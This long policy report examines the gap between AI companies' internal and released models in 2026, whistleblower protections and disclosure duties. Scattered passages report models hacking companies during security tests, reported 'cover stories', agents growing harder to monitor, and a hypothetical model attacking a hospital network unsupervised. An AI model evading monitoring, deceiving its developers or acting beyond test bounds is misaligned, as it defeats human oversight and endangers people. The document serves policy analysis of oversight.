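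OpenAI adds that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, and as models approach that floor, a small drop in perplexity will reflect a larger gain in ability, so the monthly pace used above will become misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may partly be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible because OpenAI tested on a fairly small amount of text.

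### Anthropic's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his own company's pre-training losses and index scores, including those of three internal models. The difference between the internal models' scores and those of the best released Claude on the chart is the most direct measure of the capability gap that any company's disclosures have allowed.

| Month (2026) | Internal model | Best released Claude | Lead in points | Lead in months |
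|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| September | 181.8 | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| November | 186.3 | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

The last column uses the recent pace of public Claude models, which rose from 169.9 with Fable 5 in June to 179.4 with Fable 5.2 in November, or 1.9 points a month. If that pace continues, public models could close the November lead in three and a half months. At the slower pace that Anthropic had found for its models up to Opus 4.6, the same lead would have taken about six months to build.

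A second method, which doesn't assume any pace of progress, is to find when the internal models passed Fable 5.2. The August model scored below Fable 5.2 and the September model scored above it, so Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.2 about two or three months before customers did. The pre-training losses fit this fairly well, at 0.238 for the August model and 0.237 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan says the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic currently uses in-house. It is therefore a working tool rather than a one-off experiment.

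It also seems to have led every rival's public model on the chart, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the comparison between companies is unreliable. This matters less when comparing one Claude model with another. Anthropic's losses are around 0.23 and OpenAI's around 0.75 because the companies use different texts and divide them differently, so the losses cannot be compared between companies at all.

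### Has the gap grown?

At Anthropic, the gap between internal and public models grew almost sixfold between August and November 2026. Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation, or Anthropic may have given the August model less of it than the others. The growth doesn't seem to have come from pre-training, because the internal models' lead in loss hardly changed, at 0.010 in August and 0.012 in both September and November. Release dates do not explain it either, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the gap is normally narrowest just after a release.

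Mythos Preview's lead of about eight points in April was larger than the November lead, if Anthropic's two sets of figures are on the same scale. The gap between internal and public models seems to widen while a company works on its next model and to close again when it releases one.

The widest gap that can be estimated from published scores came in 2024, just before OpenAI released o1-preview that September. The best public model on Anthropic's index at the time was apparently Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 130 points. OpenAI already had a version of o1 internally, and the version it later released scored 142.5. This suggests a gap of up to 12.5 points, or 11 months at the rate scores were rising in those years, though the internal version may have been somewhat weaker than the released one. Even so, the gap was probably larger in summer 2024, when Mira Murati called OpenAI's internal models "not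 that far ahead," than in November 2026, when employees were telling Axios that theirs were too powerful to release.

So there is no steady growth from 2024 to 2026. What has changed is the pace, and this affects how much a given lag matters:

gap in points ≈ release lag × monthly progress

With a three-month lag before release, an internal model would have led public ones by about 3.4 points at the old pace of improvement, and leads by about 5.7 at the 2026 pace. A company can therefore widen the capability gap by improving its models faster, even if it doesn't hold them back for longer.

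The best independent evidence on the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to help from AI.

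Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Progress had also accelerated before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's work helps estimate monthly progress, which is needed to convert a gap between models into months, but it does not measure how far ahead companies' internal models are.

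Index points may also exaggerate how much more useful an internal model is than a public one. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does much better on tests than in real work, where tasks are less tidy. He relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR had estimated that Opus 4.6, a public model from February, could complete software tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The two measurements use different tasks, but the difference is large enough to support Naam's point.

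Anthropic's staff would probably disagree with him. Those using its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Charnock and colleagues cite a fourfold increase for Mythos Preview. But these figures are people's impressions of their own work, some of them from informal polls on the office chat system, and producing more code does not necessarily speed up the development of the next model by the same factor.

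### What outsiders could have known

The disclosure gap changed differently from the capability gap. In August, Anthropic's internal model was barely ahead of its public one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR had compared the public version of that month's risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In December the capability gap was nearly six times as wide, but the scores were public.

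METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was more specific about what the August report had missed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR disagreed with Anthropic's judgement and did not accuse anyone of hiding a result. But the effect on the public was much the same as if one had been hidden, because the people with the data had published the more reassuring reading.

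In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" a further threshold, for dramatically faster progress due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is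 serious for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But it would also justify withholding almost anything about an unusually good model, and outsiders cannot tell when a company is overusing it.

Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes the internal models. Insiders who said that progress was faster than the public realised were right about this, though the outsiders who doubted them had drawn a fair conclusion from the data they had.

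Outsiders also could not have worked out the internal models' abilities from the amount of computing power involved. According to 机器之心, McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, many of them far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for frontier models.

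Companies have begun to pressure one another to publish more. When OpenAI released its perplexity figures, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign its exit agreement in 2024, thanked the company for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might have to wait until mid-December to respond, because securities law restricts what a company can say just after selling shares to the public. Anthropic published within two weeks. Microsoft had already released its own figure, and commentators called on Google to do the same.

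Much of the evidence is still missing. OpenAI has given the perplexity of its unreleased November model but no score for its abilities after reinforcement learning, the source of o1's advantage. Anthropic has given an index score but not the internal tests behind it. If governments or companies set limits based on perplexity, developers will have a reason to make their models' perplexity look worse. Kaplan warns that they could do this at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low perplexity.

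## What the law protects and what companies must disclose

Outsiders can compare Anthropic's internal models with its released ones only because Anthropic published the scores. When a company doesn't publish such results, the public can learn them only if an employee talks or a law makes the company report them. American law gives employees some protection when they go to officials, but almost none when they go to the press. Most of the documents required under the new reporting rules are confidential.

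Suppose an engineer in California helps train Heron, the imaginary unreleased model from earlier examples. In an internal trial, she watches it break into a copy of a hospital's network without human guidance. Her employer has not told anyone outside the company. She thinks the ability is dangerous and wants to tell her manager, a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist.

The company might sue her for revealing its secrets, and it might also fire her. Different laws deal with each risk, but most of them help only if she suspects that the company has broken a rule, and building Heron doesn't break one. The table shows whom she could tell with some legal protection.

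| Rules | Manager | Regulator | Member of Congress | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade secret immunity | Rarely needed | Yes, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law | Probably, on the same terms | No |
| US securities law | Yes, about fraud, if the company's shares trade publicly | Yes, the SEC | Yes, about fraud, if the shares trade publicly | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Yes, about a suspected violation | Yes, about a suspected violation | Clearest for a committee holding an inquiry | No |
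| SB 53, for staff who handle safety risks | Yes, about a catastrophic danger | Yes, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Unclear | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, about a breach of EU law | Yes, about a breach of EU law | No | In limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Trade secrets and investors

Heron's test results are almost certainly a trade secret, because competitors would value them and the company keeps them confidential. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity under federal and state trade secret law to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't expressly cover a claim that a researcher broke a confidentiality agreement, and it doesn't excuse her for opening files she had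 no right to see.

If the engineer thinks her company has broken a law, she can take Heron's results to a lawyer or the state attorney general without much fear of a trade secret case. The immunity may not apply if she thinks Heron is dangerous but doesn't think the company has broken a law.

Under securities law, a researcher can also report to the SEC, even if her contract forbids it. The SEC's rule against hindering such reports, which OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked in 2024, applies to private companies too. If her report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, she can receive 10% to 30% of the money.

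In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, protects whistleblowers from being fired only if they have already reported to the SEC. If the engineer tells her manager first, as many whistleblowers do, and the company fires her before she reports to the SEC, Dodd-Frank does not protect her. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to managers and to Congress, but mainly at companies with publicly traded shares. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the press.

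She also needs a fraud to report. A false statement counts only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Suppose the chief executive tells investors that none of the company's models can attack a network unaided. Heron can, so the statement is false, and it might well be material because the ability could delay a release or bring lawsuits. Her case is much weaker if the chief executive never mentions the subject. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the relevant part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can. "All our models passed our safety tests" would be a half-truth if the testers had left Heron out.

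This law suits the insiders of 2025, who said that a model was weaker than its maker claimed, better than it suits her. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the SEC has settled cases against two investment advisers over "AI washing", or overstating their use of AI. Investors lose money when they pay for an exaggerated model, but usually not when they buy into a company whose technology is better than it admits. A hidden strength could instead hurt people who sell their shares too cheaply, such as staff selling them back to an employer that knows about Heron.

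### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the first state law to protect AI employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. California's general whistleblower law, which still applies, already covered any employee who reasonably believed that an employer was breaking the law.

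SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, could identify only OpenAI and xAI as such companies in January 2026. It is less clear whether Anthropic qualifies, because most of its 2026 releases fell below that threshold. A single model above the threshold is enough to qualify a company, even if the model is unfinished or never released. The whistleblower rules then cover all of the company's general-purpose models, however small.

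The protection for reporting a danger covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer trains models, so she may not qualify. LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security and a narrow one only some members of the safety team, and a court may have to choose. A contractor hired to run the hospital trial would probably have no protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors among them. This is a serious omission because, as LawAI notes, AI companies often use contractors to attack and evaluate their models.

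The danger must also be very large. The engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by one of these routes:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
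- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Heron's attack fits the second route if Heron would act unsupervised. If the engineer fears that criminals would use Heron to attack hospitals, LawAI thinks her report would fall outside the law, no matter how many people might die. She may not know which is more likely. She would also have to argue that one break-in could seriously harm more than 50 patients, whereas New York protects reports of significant harm to a single person. The "reasonable cause" standard does help her, because she doesn't have to turn out to be right.

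The engineer may do better to report that the company broke its own safety framework. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking the framework is therefore illegal for these companies, and any employee can report it to a government agency under the general law. It is also illegal for them to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless they made it reasonably and in good faith, and employees can report that in the same way. If the company promised in its framework to run a cyberattack test before staff began using a model heavily, and managers skipped the test for Heron, she could report that without proving that anyone might die.

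SB 53 lets covered staff report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not expressly protect staff who tell the public, even when the danger is imminent.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. LawAI points out that employees may use the channel if they act in good faith, but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. Nothing expressly stops the company from trying to work out who wrote a report, and it could do so quickly if only eight people saw Heron's trial.

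If the company fires a covered employee, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order the company to pay her legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so the main deterrent is the prospect of a private lawsuit.

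It is less clear what her report would achieve. LawAI says the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. But the attorney general may pass her report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Outsiders cannot yet tell how often staff have used these provisions, because the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

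### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Kim alleges Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was to present on safety to the company's leaders. He also accuses Ba of flouting Elon Musk's instructions on safety testing. Kim now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

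According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim also claims that Ba misrepresented measurements of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid audits that EU law required, and that Ba indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than a poorly performing one. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when these reports appeared, and no ruling in the case has become public. The allegations concern how xAI tested its products, not a hidden ability.

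California's governor signed SB 53 about two weeks after the firing, so Kim's case depends on older law, which protects reports of illegality rather than danger. This is probably why his complaint says that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". A claim about a particular breach is normally stronger than a prediction, but his claim about European audits may not be covered, because California's general law refers to local, state and federal rules.

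The timing of the dismissal favours Kim but doesn't establish why xAI fired him. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a similar dispute at OpenAI, which fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on proof is meant for disputes like this about why an employee was fired. But a warning about a product's effect on children would probably not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so even a safety executive might have to rely on other laws.

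### Reporting to the European Union

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people than California's law, including contractors, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer for what an employee reports. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool that Transformer describes as a secure way for whistleblowers to report concerns.

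Under the directive, an employee can go to the authorities without complaining internally first. Of the rules considered here, only the directive can protect her if she talks to a journalist. It does so if she reported to the authorities and they failed to act properly in time, normally within three months. She can go straight to the press if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or achieve little. If she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, the company can't hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

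The directive requires a breach of EU law, though, and Heron may not involve one. The AI Act regulates models on the European market and excludes research, testing and development before release. A model that a company uses only for its own coding in San Francisco may fall outside it entirely. The engineer would have a stronger case if the company already sold Heron in Europe and had left the hospital trial out of its report to the AI Office. Even then, someone fired in California under an American contract would struggle to get a European court to help. The directive is much more useful to an AI company's staff in Dublin or Paris.

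### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill several of these gaps. It covers current staff, former employees and contractors, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It lists regulators, law enforcement, managers and any member of Congress as recipients, but not journalists.

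An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to a federal court if the department took longer than 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. Transformer cites the example of Meta, which used an arbitration clause to stop a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her book about the company.

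The bill would be the engineer's best option under American law, but it may leave a gap. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information and does not mention trade secrets. It would cover reports of danger alone, while the existing trade secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A company might therefore argue that revealing Heron's results to describe a danger was not lawful. Congress could close the gap by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

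The bill is not close to becoming law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the U.S. Senate sent it to its health, education and labour committee. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. The House version had not reached committee debate and amendment by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both versions lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen its proposals before passing them.

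Congress might also weaken California's existing protection. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would set national rules for the most capable models. The office of Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, confirmed that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. According to a summary that Trahan released on 19 November, the bill would instead keep state laws that protect people more, but the new text had not appeared a week later. If Congress displaced SB 53's safety duties and did not pass the whistleblower bill, Californian staff would have fewer violations to report.

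### What companies promise their staff

A company's own policy matters to anyone who complains internally first. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Transformer gives that date, but AIWI's history gives October in one place and April in another, possibly because OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline in April. OpenAI said when it published the policy that it had long had it, so staff could presumably use it before then.

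OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, which the company expanded in January 2026, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies such as the SEC. Staff can also use a hotline at any hour. Transformer found that the reporting channels run through OpenAI's legal team, which is the policy's weak point because that team would also defend the company if the employee sued. AIWI adds that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, and that OpenAI might use the confidentiality of legal advice to withhold an investigation's findings from a court. AIWI is not neutral, since it campaigns for stronger policies, but an engineer with concerns would want answers to the same questions.

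Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy in late 2025. According to AIWI, Anthropic had shared details by January 2026 and promised the full text, but OpenAI was then the only major AI company that had published a complete policy. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches to the executive in charge of the framework. Complaints about that executive's own conduct could go to members of the board. The executive, rather than the company's lawyers, therefore reviews other reports first, but also has the most to lose from a finding that the framework failed.

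The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, scores companies on whether they have said clearly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. AIWI gives the results from January 2026:

| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | 0 |

A zero means the company has disclosed no such protection, though it may have one internally. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about their policies. Another AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch would not name, sent his group a legal demand to stop campaigning for companies to publish these policies.

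Koch also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not committed to doing so when Transformer's article appeared. Without such figures, an employee choosing between the hotline and the attorney general can't tell whether anyone has ever used the hotline successfully.

### Duties to report internal use

If companies had a duty to report, the public would not have to rely on one engineer to speak out. SB 53 creates such a duty for large developers, and it covers unreleased models. These developers must publish frameworks that describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this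 risk.

The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments of internal models, but amendments removed this requirement, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The public gets a report only when a company first lets outsiders use a model. Releasing it to a few selected customers counts, but giving testers access to evaluate it does not. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the report, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

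Even the duty to inform the state is loose. It requires the company to write a summary of an assessment but doesn't specify test scores. A company could honestly report that it considers the risk from Heron low without mentioning the hospital trial. If the summary were misleading, the engineer could report that as a violation, but she would first have to find out what was in it.

SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed how much this requirement leaves out. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during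 security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

SB 53 probably did not require either company to report these events. Most of its incident categories involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The "cover stories" that Axios' sources described in November might qualify if the models produced them during ordinary work. California would then receive a report, but the public might see only an anonymised summary the following year.

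The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal proposal prompted by the Hugging Face attack, has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties, so it might not have applied to that attack.

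In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Measure 7.1 of the code, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires companies to report how they have used each model and expect to use it, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This would cover a model that helps to train its successors. The reports go to the AI Office rather than the public. The obligation is tied to putting the model on the European market, so an internal-only model like Anthropic's Model 2 might never need a report. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025.

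New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

Charnock and colleagues object that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a company should reveal about internal use. They propose a list of questions under four headings:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal model is related to public ones, how far it exceeds them in areas such as hacking, how it scores on two tests of research and programming, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
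- **Usage:** what work it does, whether it runs unsupervised for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, whether testers have tried to make it fool the monitors, and how it scores on tests for misalignment.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what the company plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour.

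Companies would update the test scores after each major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Heron's company would then have to say that its unreleased model was far better at hacking than anything it sold, and the engineer could compare that specific statement with what she saw.

The choice of tests is a weakness because, as Charnock and colleagues admit, the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on both. Anthropic found much the same with its own tests. The questions about unsupervised work and human review have no maximum score, so they should stay informative for longer.

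### The companies' case for secrecy

The most familiar argument against disclosure is commercial. Rivals can infer a company's research strategy from how it divides its computing power, and if they hear of a training run, they know months ahead what is coming. Charnock and colleagues would let companies give such details to auditors and regulators first and publish them later, or publish only broad summaries. That answers most of the objection, since a rival gains little from learning that a competitor's model writes code unsupervised for several hours at a time.

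Publication may also speed up the race. If one company announces that it has moved much of its computing power to automated research, others may feel they have to follow. Anthropic gave a similar reason for cutting details from METR's assessment in the autumn. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and would send such figures only to regulators, or to outside experts under non-disclosure agreements. This is sensible for figures useful mainly to competitors, but it is harder to justify for the bare fact that a model has a dangerous ability, because the people it might harm need time to prepare.

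Hospitals could repair their networks if they knew about Heron, but a detailed account of the trial would also show attackers what to try, and a description of the company's monitoring would help someone evade it. A misaligned model might also learn how to get past safeguards from published descriptions of them. These risks do not require the company to hide that the ability exists, and Anthropic did not hide it with Mythos. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers access to unpublished safeguard filters, and that the testers found weaknesses, which the companies then fixed.

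Companies also have a less respectable motive for secrecy, since the truth may look bad. A report that a model works for days with little supervision could draw regulators' attention or frighten customers. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reporting can't remove this risk, since a regulator may be alarmed too, but argue that companies gain from finding problems before they become accidents. This argument won't always persuade a company whose rivals disclose less, which is a good reason to apply the duty to all companies.

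Confidential reporting deals with most of these objections, but only if the officials who read the reports can assess them. LawAI says that California's emergency office and attorney general both need access to specialised expertise, and that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An official who received an accurate summary of Heron's trial might therefore understand the danger no better than the engineer did, and have no more power to stop it.

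## How the cases compare, and how far such claims can be believed

The main cases gave outsiders, such as officials and newspaper readers, very different amounts of evidence for judging an employee's claims about an unreleased model.

| Case | Claim | How specific | Speaker | Company's reply | What happened to the speaker | What later evidence confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 2022 | The model is sentient | Published transcript | Named | Denial; confidentiality | Google fired him | The conversations, but not sentience |
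| Google, 2023 | Far stronger systems exist inside | Some features, no documents | Named | Open about a larger model | Had already lost his job | Larger models, but not the system he described |
| Q*, 2023 | A discovery could threaten humanity | Very vague | Anonymous, second-hand | Mostly silence | Unknown | The research, but not the letter |
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | Companies withhold what they know about risks | Vague, apart from Microsoft's test of GPT-4 | Seven named, six anonymous | Partial agreement from OpenAI; denial from Microsoft | No known punishment | Microsoft's test |
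| Grok 3, 2025 | It ranks below OpenAI's models for coding | Provisional opinion | Named | Confidentiality | Resigned | Little to confirm |
| Llama 4, 2025 | Leaders suggested training on test questions | Fairly specific | Anonymous | Denial | Said they had resigned | Only that Meta advertised a different version's score |
| Pangu, 2025 | Huawei renamed rivals' models | Specific | Anonymous | Denial of copying | Unknown | Probable copying of one model |
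| Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | Companies are racing towards AI they can't control | Mostly forecasts | Named | Partial agreement | Coxon resigned; Hubinger seems to have stayed | Colleagues' fears, but not the forecasts |
| OpenAI safety researchers, October 2026 | OpenAI is losing the ability to monitor its agents | Vague in public | Named | Confidentiality; partial agreement | OpenAI had already fired them | OpenAI agrees that monitoring needs protection |
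| Axios' sources, November 2026 | Unreleased models are far stronger and hard to control | Several allegations, no figures | Anonymous | Partial agreement | Nothing known | A lead of some months, and delays, but not hidden reasoning |

### How the companies replied

A company's denial deserves weight if someone could prove it false. Google ran little risk when it denied that LaMDA was sentient, because no test could prove it wrong. The better reason to accept its position was that almost every AI researcher who commented agreed with it, as Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*. Meta's denial about Llama 4 was riskier, since a former employee with the training records could have contradicted it. But even a risky denial can be false, as when Microsoft flatly denied a specific claim about GPT-4 and turned out to be wrong.

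A refusal to comment is very weak evidence, because companies refuse to discuss unreleased products whether or not the story is true. OpenAI declined to comment for Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, even though Q* was a real project.

A company's appeal to confidentiality is more informative, because it implies that the leaked information is real. It supports the speaker's facts but doesn't bear on the speaker's interpretation of them. Lemoine's transcript was genuine, for example, but his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient didn't follow from it.

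OpenAI made an appeal of this kind around the start of October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, while it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. He wrote in a post, included in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI gave him one reason, how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking anything.

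OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that the firings were unrelated to their safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* has the full statement. Neither side has published the messages to METR. The evidence that would show who is right is confidential, as with Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024.

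In the same statement, OpenAI agreed with the researchers that keeping frontier models open to monitoring needs a commitment from the whole industry. This kind of partial agreement became the usual reply in 2026. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic's spokesperson said in KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". After the Axios report in November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) counts this as confirming some of the report. His statement confirms that Anthropic was worried enough to wait, but it is not evidence that models were hiding their reasoning.

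Google had done something similar in March 2023, a month before Lemoine said the company had far better technology in reserve. *A.I. needs 'a new space in our world,' says fired Google engineer* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Sundar Pichai comparing Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars.

Meta and Huawei denied claims that made their models look worse, while OpenAI and Anthropic partly agreed with claims that made theirs look formidable. This pattern in the replies should make readers suspicious.

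### What an insider's word is worth

The best reason to believe insiders is that they have seen the models. Axios argued in September that this made it reckless to ignore them, but admitted that their warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, distrusts the companies' proposals but accepts that they know more than he does. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, he wrote to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab".

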